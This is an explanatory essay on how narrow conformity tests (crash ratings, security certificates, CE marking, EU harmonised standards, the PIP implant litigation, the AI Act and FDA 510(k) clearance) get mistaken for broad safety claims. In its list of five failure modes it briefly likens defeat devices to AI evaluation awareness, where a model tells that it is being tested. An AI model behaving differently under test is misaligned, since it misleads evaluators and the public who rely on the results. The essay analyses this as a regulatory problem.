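# Narrow Conformity Tests and Broad Safety Claims in Medical Devices, Security Products, Cars and AI

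## What a certificate states and what people infer from it

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, rates cars by running them into barriers. For *Small overlap gap* (2016), it took seven small SUVs that had earned a "good" rating with the barrier at the driver's front corner and repeated the crash at the passenger's corner. Only one would have earned a "good" rating on that side, and the worst would have earned a "poor" rating.

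The original ratings were accurate about one person in one kind of crash, but people misread them as ratings of the whole car. Anyone who relies on conformity assessment, the procedure that decides whether a product meets stated requirements, can make the same mistake. Hip implants, firewalls and cars all go through some version of this procedure before sale. Regulators, buyers and judges usually want a pass to support a safety claim, meaning a statement about harm in real use. Whether it does depends on the untested properties, which are the features, conditions of use or groups of users that matter for safety and that the test did not cover. AI developers and governments now face this question too, because they rely on evaluations (structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour) when they decide what is safe to release.

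### From requirement to safety claim

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Neither definition mentions safety, and the standard deliberately leaves "conformity" undefined.

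Six stages lead from a stated need to a belief about safety: requirement, test method, sample, result, certificate and safety claim. Information can be lost at each stage. A water pipe is a good example. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses one to explain what a standard does.

Before a product can be tested, someone has to turn a concern about it into a requirement, such as the pressure a pipe must withstand. However careful the laboratory is, its tests won't cover a hazard that the requirements leave out. A pipe can withstand the required pressure and still leach lead into the water. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, which is a bad fit if the aim is confidence in the pot's electrical safety.

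The test method for a pipe sets the pressure, duration and temperature so that different laboratories can get the same result. Pipes in the ground freeze, age and bear the weight of lorries, and a test under constant conditions leaves most of this out.

The laboratory applies the method to a sample. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an assessor may choose the sample by a fixed procedure, an automated system or professional judgement. The choice matters because units vary. Carnahan and Phelps caution that inspection generally demonstrates conformity only for the items inspected, or for the lot they came from.

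The result then records the measurement only as a pass or a fail, without the margin. A pipe that burst just above the required pressure and a pipe that held at double that pressure both pass.

A certificate reports the decision, and careful issuers also record many of its limits. In *Certificato n. 15/2026* (2026), Italy's national cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, certifies a backup program called Commvault Platform under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The certificate applies to one release in one configuration. Its target of evaluation, the exact part and configuration that the certificate covers, excludes the library that does all of the program's encryption, although that library has a separate validation. The evaluation covered backing up one virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a server), although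 customers can back up whole groups of them. The evaluators concluded that the program resists attackers with "basic" attack potential. The agency adds that it neither endorses nor warrants the product, and that certification is "not a guarantee that no vulnerabilities exist".

A certificate also applies only to a specific version of a product. According to CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, even an update from version 1.0 to 1.0.1 takes a product outside its certificate, though a separate process can bring updates back under it. A customer who promptly installs a security fix may therefore be running an uncertified version.

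Nobody signs the final claim, that the product is safe. Readers infer it themselves, and authorities have tried to prevent this. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a medical device for sale through premarket notification if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that creates the impression of approval commits misbranding. The wording was the same in FindLaw's copy of the rule, last updated in January 2025.

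Manufacturers put the letters CE on toys, electrical goods, medical devices and many other products to declare that the products meet EU rules. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) states that the marking is not a marketing tool. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) states that people who buy a toy car, contact lenses or a bicycle helmet with the marking "cannot assume that the product is safe".

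Still, it seems unfair to blame readers entirely, because officials describe the system in terms that invite the inference. The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) describes the aim as showing public authorities that products meet the law, particularly on users' health and safety. Carnahan and Phelps call conformity to a standard an efficient way to inform buyers about a product's safety and suitability. A certificate would also be hard to sell if it supported no beliefs about anything outside the laboratory.

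### Products, designs, production systems and organisations

Certificates also differ in what the assessor looked at, and the difference is easy to miss because the logo may be the same.

The most direct approach is to examine the very item that someone will use. EU law provides for this through unit verification, which suits a one-off pressure vessel but would be impractical for mass-produced kettles. People need to infer little from the result, because the item that passed and the item in use are identical on the day of the test.

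For mass production, assessors more often certify a design. In what EU law calls type examination, a notified body (a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products or quality systems before sale) examines the technical design and, where the procedure requires it, a specimen of the planned production. After that, as the European Commission explained in its 2009 note, the only remaining question is whether the units produced match the approved type. This is cheaper than testing each unit against the law. Vehicle type approval works in the same way. An authority approves a design after tests on sample vehicles, and the approval then covers every vehicle built to that design. If the approved design contains an error, or a hazard that the examination missed, every unit built to it will have the same problem.

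A notified body certifies a production system by assessing the manufacturer's quality controls. It gathers evidence about the manufacturer's ability to produce conforming units, but need not test every unit itself.

Organisations can hold certificates too. ISO 9001 sets requirements for managing quality and ISO 27001 for managing information security. An auditor checks that a company's written policies meet the standard and that the company follows them. Carnahan and Phelps class this as management system certification, separate from product certification. A company could earn this certificate and still consistently make a badly designed product.

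The CE marking does little to show a shopper which conformity procedure a product went through. The 2009 note treats the various EU procedures as legally equivalent but says they are "not technically identical in terms of methods". The identification number of a notified body sometimes follows the letters, but the European Commission's 2022 guide requires it only where the body took part in the production phase. A product without a number may have had no outside assessment, or a notified body may have approved its design and left production to the maker. The European Union's *CE marking* page, written for businesses, says more simply that the number must appear if a manufacturer uses a notified body. Anyone who relied on that page would wrongly conclude that no notified body had examined a product when one had examined only its design.

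### Who tests and who pays

A product's assessor can be its maker (a first party), someone with a user's interest in it, such as a large purchaser (a second party), or a body independent of the maker with no such interest (a third party). ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for statements by third parties and call a maker's own statement a "declaration". The CE marking is a declaration by these definitions, because the manufacturer affixes it on its sole responsibility, even where a notified body has done some of the checking. No central EU body grants permission.

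Declarations are not necessarily lax. Carnahan and Phelps say they generally suit cases where a nonconforming product would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where authorities can remove bad products from the market. For riskier goods, the law tends to require assessment by an outsider.

The manufacturer usually pays the outside assessor. The European Union tells manufacturers that they must bear the costs of conformity assessment. In the Italian case, Commvault's Austrian company sponsored the evaluation, a private laboratory in Budapest carried it out, and the Italian certification body supervised the work and issued the certificate. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. Paying a fee doesn't count as control, so a laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees is still a third party, though it has a commercial reason to keep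 its clients happy. Accreditation is meant to address this by having another body check the assessors' competence and impartiality.

The European Commission noted in 2009 that manufacturers' laboratories are sometimes more competent than independent ones, particularly for new and complex products that only the manufacturer knows how to test. EU law therefore lets accredited in-house bodies do some assessments, provided that they stay separate from the design, production and sales departments. IIHS, by contrast, gets its money from insurers, who have to pay when a crash injures someone.

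### Five ways the inference fails

A pass can be perfectly genuine and the safety claim still wrong. The reasons fall into five groups, which call for different remedies.

1. The law widens the result. Legislators attach a broad legal consequence to a narrow test. EU product law contains essential requirements, which are broad safety duties, and harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request to give those duties detail. A product that meets a cited harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities assume, until someone shows otherwise, that it meets the requirements which the standard covers. If the standard deals poorly with a hazard, the presumption can carry the product past it.

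2. The test conditions are milder than use. The laboratory measures the right property, but for a shorter time, under smaller loads or with easier users than the product will meet.

3. The certified scope is smaller than the product. The evaluators did sound work on one component, version or configuration, and customers then run something larger or newer.

4. Makers improve only what is tested. Engineers with a limited budget will strengthen the part of the structure that the barrier hits. The improvement is real, but the better score stops being a guide to the parts that nobody hit.

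5. The product recognises the test. A defeat device is a part or program that detects test conditions and makes the product perform better under them than in normal use. The measurement is then correct about behaviour that customers never see. AI models raise the same difficulty through evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that a test is under way, and no engineer has to build that ability in on purpose.

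More testing helps with only some of these problems. Harsher conditions address tests that are too mild, and a wider scope addresses certificates that cover only part of a product. If makers design their products to pass the test, a wider test leads them to work on more of the product, but only as far as the new test reaches. If a product can recognise when it is being tested, more tests achieve little unless the tester can disguise them. A laboratory can do nothing about problems caused by the legal consequences of a pass.

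### Why regulators use narrow tests

The properties a laboratory can measure are narrow almost by definition, and safety is not one of them.

Carnahan and Phelps want standards to be precise and to contain requirements for objective verification, so that results are repeatable no matter who does the testing. The broader alternative is to have an inspector judge a product against general requirements. An experienced inspector may well notice the coffee pot's heating element when the standard omits it, but another may not, and Carnahan and Phelps describe inspection as the more subjective method. A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, can also cover more, but someone has to judge each argument on its merits.

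Cost limits crash testing more than it may seem. Testing both front corners at three speeds with three sizes of occupant would wreck eighteen cars of each model, not counting side-impact tests. A tester who can't afford that has to choose, and IIHS chose the driver's side, reasonably, because every car on the road has a driver and many carry no passenger.

A fixed test also lets buyers compare products and lets governments accept one another's results. Buyers can rank two cars that hit the same barrier at 40 miles per hour. They could not do this if each maker had designed a test around its own car's weak points, although such tests might well reveal more about each car. Other countries in the Common Criteria arrangements recognise the Italian certificate at its level of assurance without repeating the fourteen-month evaluation.

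Finally, a narrow test gives an authority something to enforce. An official who wants a pipe off the market can prove that it burst below the required pressure, without a contest between experts over whether it is "unsafe". Manufacturers also benefit, because they know in advance what they have to meet, and a performance requirement leaves them free to choose the material and design. World Trade Organization rules also favor narrow tests, since they bar members from applying conformity assessment more strictly than they need for adequate confidence in imported goods, taking account of the risks.

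Regulators rarely intend the test to be the only safeguard. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for instance, requires independent testing of children's products and combines it with civil and criminal penalties, checks on imports and goods already on sale, and a recall system. The European Commission calls assessment before sale and surveillance after it "complementary and equally necessary". A narrow test is much easier to defend where surveillance after sale works, because without it, whatever the test left out goes unchecked until people get hurt.

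## How meeting a standard becomes a legal presumption of safety in the EU

EU product laws mostly state what a product must achieve and leave the engineering detail to standards. Radio equipment is a good example because the Commission recently took a set of cybersecurity standards through every stage and published its reasons for trusting only part of them.

### From a legal duty to the CE marking

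The process starts with essential requirements. Under the EU's 2014 directive on radio equipment, the requirements for connected devices include not harming the network, protecting personal data and, for devices that transfer money, guarding against fraud. A laboratory can't test a baby monitor against a duty as broad as protecting personal data.

The Commission therefore requests a standard. For connected radio equipment, it sent the request to CEN and Cenelec, two European standards organisations (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138*, 2025). Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) that such a request names the legal provisions the standard should support, sets target dates and indicates what sort of document the Commission expects.

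National delegations then write the draft, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex links each requirement in the standard to the legal provision it supports, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check those links. Finally, the national standards bodies comment and vote.

At this point the standard has no special legal force. *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, by the newsletter writer adamleonsmith, points out that the standards organisations could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The standard gains that force when the Commission, after its own assessment, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. This typically happens months or even years after the standard comes out.

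From the day the standard is cited, a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity. The manufacturer completes the assessment procedure the law prescribes, obtains a notified body's certificate if the procedure requires one, signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking.

Standards can also affect who does the checking. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that makers of toys and some kinds of machinery can avoid outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards, which also set the test for these products.

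### What the presumption covers and who has to rebut it

The presumption covers only what the cited standard covers, so meeting a standard on radio interference creates no presumption about electric shocks. The presumption is also about compliance with the law, which isn't quite the same as safety. But if the law requires a product to be safe and officials presume that it complies, then for most practical purposes they presume it is safe.

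Bisconti and Galisai describe the effect as a shift in the burden of evidence. The maker still has to comply with the law, but no longer has to justify in detail how it did so. An authority that doubts the product has to show that it fails the essential requirement, for example by testing something the standard leaves out. If the authority shows this, the maker can't use meeting the standard as a defence.

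Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a maker can rely on other evidence instead. adamleonsmith explains that the maker must then document how that evidence connects to the essential requirements. Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can also object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation.

The presumption doesn't bind an injured person who sues. Jacobs and colleagues warn manufacturers that the CE marking gives no protection against product liability, and that passing an assessment often isn't enough to conclude that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement. Still, rebutting the presumption takes time, money and a reason to suspect the product. An authority with a small laboratory budget will probably look first at products that don't meet the standard.

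### A standard that a device without a password can meet

The radio equipment request produced the EN 18031 standards. Part 1 covers internet-connected equipment in general; part 2 covers equipment that processes personal data, including toys, wearables and childcare devices; and part 3 covers equipment that handles virtual money. The European Commission cited all three in January 2025, but with restrictions.

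The most important restriction concerns passwords. The clauses on default passwords allow manufacturers to make passwords optional for users. The Commission concluded that a device with an optional password would not properly address the risk of unauthorised access, and that its conformity with the essential requirements "would not be ensured". It therefore withheld the presumption from any product that lets the user choose not to set and use a password.

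Suppose a company makes a baby monitor with a camera, follows the password clauses exactly and lets parents skip the password. A laboratory could correctly report that the monitor meets those clauses, even though a stranger who finds it online might be able to watch the child. The monitor would meet the standard but fail the requirement to protect privacy. Someone would have to compare the standard with the purpose of the law to find the problem.

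The Commission found two more gaps of this kind. Part 2 lists several acceptable ways to control access to toys and childcare devices, but some may be incompatible with parental control. The presumption therefore applies only where the maker ensures that a parent or guardian has control. Part 3 lists ways to secure software updates, such as digital signatures and secure communication channels. The Commission considered none of them sufficient alone for equipment that handles financial assets, and withheld the presumption from those criteria altogether.

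Without the presumption, the maker can still sell the password-free monitor if it proves compliance another way, but the radio equipment directive then requires it to use a notified body. A parent can't tell from "EN 18031" on a data sheet which option the maker chose.

Restrictions like these are fairly common. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2191* (2022), in its version of December 2025, lists the cited standards for radio equipment. One of them covers avalanche beacons, the transmitters that help rescuers find people buried in snow. Meeting that standard creates no presumption about how well the receiver rejects certain unwanted signals. Such entries are good evidence that the Commission reads standards critically before citing them, but they don't show how many gaps it has missed, and the presumption still applies where it missed one.

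### The PIP implants and the duty to inspect

Certification can also fail when the product on sale differs from the one described in the design file. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants and chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, states that TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file and certified the design in March 2004 and again in May 2009. The file specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil.

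From October 2002, PIP also used a different, unauthorised gel, which French inspectors discovered in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* puts worldwide sales of the defective implants at nearly one million and the number of victims at 400,000. Of the 30,000 women in France who had the implants, more than half had them removed, and about 7,500 suffered problems such as leaking gel, infection or inflammation.

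According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing its visits in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Its certificates therefore covered a design and a quality system, but the implants surgeons were using matched neither. The presumption also played a part, because under the directive then in force a notified body "must presume" that a quality system which implemented the relevant harmonised standards met the law's requirements.

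Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and once there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether its certificate could remain valid. The court agreed that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

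This rule makes the duty to investigate further depend on evidence that may be in records nobody has a general duty to open. A manufacturer that hides its fraud well could therefore keep the stricter duty from arising.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV had enough warning. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, the appeal court in Versailles held in January 2021 that TÜV knew of nothing suggesting non-compliance and had reacted appropriately to the information it received. A month later, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable. That court's press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), reports that it admitted 13,456 claims and rejected another 6,205 because the documents didn't establish that the women had received the model TÜV certified.

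The case against TÜV rested largely on a mismatch between PIP's purchases and its production. In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV replied that an auditor could have noticed this only by separating the orders for one gel from those for many other materials and allowing for stocks and cancelled orders. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' between 2002 and 2007. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation sided with the women on the purchasing evidence. TÜV's auditors acknowledged having checked the purchasing department, and the court considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

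That settled the principle of liability, but the litigation continued. The Cour de cassation overturned the Versailles ruling and part of the Aix ruling. The Aix judges had blamed TÜV for CE markings going back to April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the judges themselves reasoned that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The open questions went to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that Lyon's judgments could face a further appeal, and that the criminal courts had found that TÜV was itself a victim of PIP's fraud. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists two more Cour de cassation rulings, from 2024, on a certifier's failure to carry out inspections that could have exposed the defect.

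Compensation has come slowly. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the Aix court had ordered payment of €3,000 to each claimant. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported average compensation of €16,555 for 13 women whose cases had gone further.

PIP deliberately deceived its auditors, so the case was not simply one of a test that was too narrow. But laboratory analysis of a few implants from the production line would probably have exposed the deception years earlier. The European Commission later issued a non-binding recommendation on unannounced audits. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices then made such audits compulsory at least once every five years.

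### The same device in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also sets essential requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 40 gives systems that meet cited harmonised standards the same presumption of conformity, with the same limits.

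The assessment procedure depends on the type of system. The procedures in the table come from Jacobs and colleagues, and the dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
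| Other listed uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

A provider of biometric software that applies a cited standard therefore obtains the presumption and can do without an outside assessor. A provider of recruitment software assesses itself whether or not it applies one. Jacobs and colleagues criticize self-assessment because the provider checks its quality management system only once, and no outsider later checks whether the provider follows it.

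For AI in regulated products, the original AI Act provided for checks of the AI system's documentation, but not always of the organisation behind it. The Commission's proposed amendment would have added checks of the organisation and dropped the explicit provisions on checking the AI system. Some notified bodies could then have approved an AI product based on the company's procedures alone, similar to what happened with PIP. The final text of the amended Article 43(3) avoids this by including the quality management system in the assessment and also applying the provisions on technical documentation and tests of the AI system.

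The standards are late. A joint committee of CEN and Cenelec is working on them, and adamleonsmith describes one of the main texts, on quality management for AI providers, as still a draft. Companies can use international standards in the meantime, but neither these nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for an organisation's management of AI carries the presumption. In the preamble to the July 2026 regulation, the European Union gives the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products.

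The delay will have effects beyond the new dates because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without assessment. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

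### What signing the Code of Practice establishes

The Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions, and which other companies build into their own products. Harmonised standards could eventually support a presumption of conformity for these models too. Until then, providers can sign a Code of Practice and rely on it to show that they comply, if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate.

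Signing a code of practice is weaker evidence than conformity with a cited standard. The European Union states in the amending regulation that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission assesses the code, in particular whether it covers the legal obligations, but doesn't examine any signatory's model. A signature shows that a company has committed to a recognised way of showing compliance. Whether the company follows the code and whether its model is safe each need separate evidence.

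### Whether AI is settled enough for standards

The missing standards may simply be late, but Bisconti and Galisai take seriously the possibility that the field isn't ready for them. A standard requires a test method that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results, and an AI model may answer the same question differently each time. Engineers can suppress this variation by keeping the software, hardware and source of randomness constant, but those conditions often differ from the ones users will meet. Small changes in the test data can also cause large drops in performance. And companies update their models often, so test results from launch go out of date.

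AI is also usually one component of something larger. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be disastrous in medical diagnosis, so a general AI standard can't set one threshold for both.

Bisconti and Galisai still think that workable standards are possible. Laboratories could measure whether important properties stay stable when conditions vary, rather than expect identical outputs, and report the spread along with the average. General standards would define the methods, and separate standards for medicine or transport would add the thresholds. Providers would decide in advance which changes to a model call for a new assessment. They might also have to publish a list of the functions they tested and the interactions they had not yet tested, which would make it harder to read too much into a pass. Bisconti and Galisai think that without such standards, every provider would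 invent its own proof and assessors would have no good way to compare the proofs.

This is a convincing case for standards, but a weaker one for attaching a presumption to them. Much of what Bisconti and Galisai propose concerns process: hazard analyses, logs, documentation and monitoring plans. A provider could do all of this conscientiously and still sell a system that fails in use. They concede that their measures don't "solve AI safety in the abstract".

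The Commission could also accept only part of an AI standard. For example, it could cite the clauses on documentation but withhold the presumption for robustness until the tests are good enough, much as it did with passwords in EN 18031. Reviewers would then have to recognise what an AI test leaves out, which is likely to be much harder than noticing that a device works without a password.

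## US device clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Most medical devices that need review in the US reach the market because they resemble a product already sold there, whereas in the EU a presumption of conformity depends on a written standard.

Congress set up this system in 1976, when it sorted devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors belong to class I, powered wheelchairs to class II and implantable pacemakers to class III. The riskiest devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance, usually from a clinical trial, that the device is safe and effective. Most others go through premarket notification, known as the 510(k) route after a section of the law. The new device has to match an older one, called its predicate device. About 98% of reviewed devices take the 510(k) route, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket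 Review* (Shapiro, 2014).

### How the comparison works

The manufacturer starts by choosing a predicate, the earlier device with which the new one will be compared. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance for companies and its own reviewers, allows the predicate to be a device sold before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved out of class III, or one cleared through the 510(k) route. A device can't serve as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. A company's own recall of a device doesn't disqualify it.

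The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, but the FDA interprets "same intended use" broadly. A plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone and a plate for fractures at its ends have the same intended use, because both hold broken long bones together. A laser for removing tattoos can also have the same intended use as one for cutting soft tissue.

The reviewer then compares the technology. If the materials, design or energy source differ significantly, the reviewer asks whether the change raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. The guidance gives the example of a knee implant with a new coating, whose maker cites an earlier knee implant with a different coating. The coatings differ chemically, but both raise the questions of whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the coating affects how well the implant stays in place. The new implant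 can therefore stay in the 510(k) route. If the change had raised a different question, the maker would have needed premarket approval or De Novo classification, a separate route for novel devices of lower risk.

Finally, the maker has to answer those questions with data, often from bench tests, which are laboratory tests of properties such as strength and wear. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but the law limits its requests to the minimum needed to decide on equivalence.

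A maker can combine features of two predicates if both have the same intended use as the new device. For example, a new dialysis catheter can combine the tip of one earlier catheter with the external part of another. The maker can't rely on one predicate for the new device's intended use and on another, with a different intended use, for its technology.

This seems a sensible way to review a modest change to a familiar product. A new trial of a near copy would cost a lot, and doctors would learn little from it. The FDA also demands more evidence the more a new device differs from its predicate. But it measures that difference from the predicate, which may itself differ from an earlier device.

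### How small differences add up

In a hypothetical example, a dialysis catheter goes on sale in 1975. A second model has a tube wall 10% thinner, to let more blood through, and matches the first in a bench burst test. A competitor cites the second catheter as its predicate, thins the wall by another 10% and uses a softer plastic. The next model cites the competitor's, thins the wall again and adds a coating. After five rounds of thinning, the wall is about 59% as thick as the original (0.9⁵). No reviewer has had to compare the latest catheter with the one from 1975. A company that proposed all these changes at once would probably have had to provide much more evidence.

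The changes can also interact. The softer plastic may have been safe in a thick wall but unsafe in a thin one. And if the burst test left out the repeated bending that happens when a patient moves, each new catheter could pass without being tested for it.

*Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Zargar and Carr that 97% of the surgical meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 descend from six devices sold before 1976. Before 1976 the FDA had no power to review new devices before sale, so a chain of predicates can lead back to a product that no agency had examined when it came out. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) describes how gaps in evidence can also pass from one predicate to the next in software.

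That ancestry doesn't make a mesh unsafe. Some of the accepted changes were presumably improvements, and decades of use also provide evidence about safety. But that evidence comes from the older product, and reviewers can miss an important difference between it and the new one. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, says this happened with metal-on-metal hip implants.

### A pacemaker lead before the Supreme Court

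The best-known judicial account of the 510(k) route comes from a case about a pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Medtronic notified the FDA in October 1982 that it planned to sell its Model 4011 lead, and the following month the FDA found the lead substantially equivalent to older ones. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

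Lohr sued in Florida. Medtronic argued that federal device law barred her claims, partly because the finding of equivalence amounted to a federal requirement about the lead's design. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). The justices quoted the appeals court's statement that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety", and reasoned that a device equivalent to a dangerous one may be dangerous too. Nobody had formally reviewed the Model 4011's design for safety or effectiveness under the 1976 law. According to figures the court cited from a 1987 congressional hearing, the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

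The ruling allowed Lohr's claims to proceed but didn't decide whether the lead was defective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval does bar common-law claims challenging the safety or effectiveness of a device sold in its approved form. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue over the design of a cleared device than an approved one, so the stronger legal protection at least goes to devices that had the deeper review.

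The court's description is a little too harsh for the modern process. In 1990 Congress wrote the equivalence test into law. For a device with different technology, the test requires evidence that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA maintains that safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision, but it distinguishes comparison with an earlier device from the independent demonstration of safety that premarket approval requires.

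### Recalls and the predicate's record

To assess how cleared devices turn out, researchers mostly count recalls, in which a company corrects or removes a product. The FDA ranks recalls in three classes, numbered in the opposite order to its device classes. A Class I recall is the most serious and involves a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

Of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, 4,007 (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates (the earlier devices they were compared with) had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have a recall than devices whose predicates had none. The size of this difference is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8 points), and only 0.8% of devices had predicates with that many ongoing recalls.

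In the same records, devices that cited more predicates had more recalls, and devices whose newest predicate was older had fewer. That last difference may be because there had been more time to find faults in the older predicates, or because older predicates belong to simpler types of product.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examines 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. It identifies predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 devices (44.1%) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer devices. Compared with matched controls, devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

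A difference this large is what one would expect if faults pass from one device to the next, but it doesn't prove that they do. A company that fixes a faulty pump will naturally cite the faulty pump as its predicate, and some types of product are hard to make safely whatever predicate the maker cites. Banning recalled predicates could therefore block some fixes. Requiring makers to show that the new device doesn't repeat the old fault would be better targeted. The FDA issued draft guidance in 2023 on choosing predicates and on when a 510(k) submission may need clinical data, but Healthcare Dive reported in August 2025 that neither document was final.

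### Why devices with stricter approval have more recalls

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017 and follows them to the end of 2019. Devices with premarket approval were recalled more often than devices cleared by comparison with an earlier one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if weak review caused most recalls.

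| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

Allowing for time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the recall hazard of cleared devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a Class I recall.

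Dubin and colleagues found that devices cleared through the 510(k) route accounted for 97% of the recalls in their data, but also for 99% of the devices in the sample. Earlier studies had often blamed the route because it accounts for most recalls.

The FDA assigns the route according to risk, so the recall rates don't show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous either. A fault that may be a nuisance in a simpler device can kill a patient with a pacemaker, so the two groups would have different recall rates even if the FDA reviewed them identically. Approved devices also more often have follow-up studies, which find problems that might otherwise go unnoticed. A fair test would require similar devices to go through both routes, which the law is designed to prevent.

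Comparing devices within one medical specialty helps only a little. In cardiology, 38 of 115 approved devices (33%) had recalls, against 474 of 3,785 cleared ones (13%). In orthopaedics, approved devices had the lower rate, with recalls for 1 of 24 (4%) against 578 of 5,375 cleared ones (11%), but a single recall among 24 devices is too little evidence for a conclusion. Cardiology devices also range from implants that keep people alive to much simpler equipment.

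The way the FDA counts devices also inflates the difference. A significant change to a cleared device requires a new 510(k), which counts as a new device. Changes to an approved device go through supplements to the original approval, and a recall that results from such a change counts against the original. One approved "device" may thus include dozens of successive versions.

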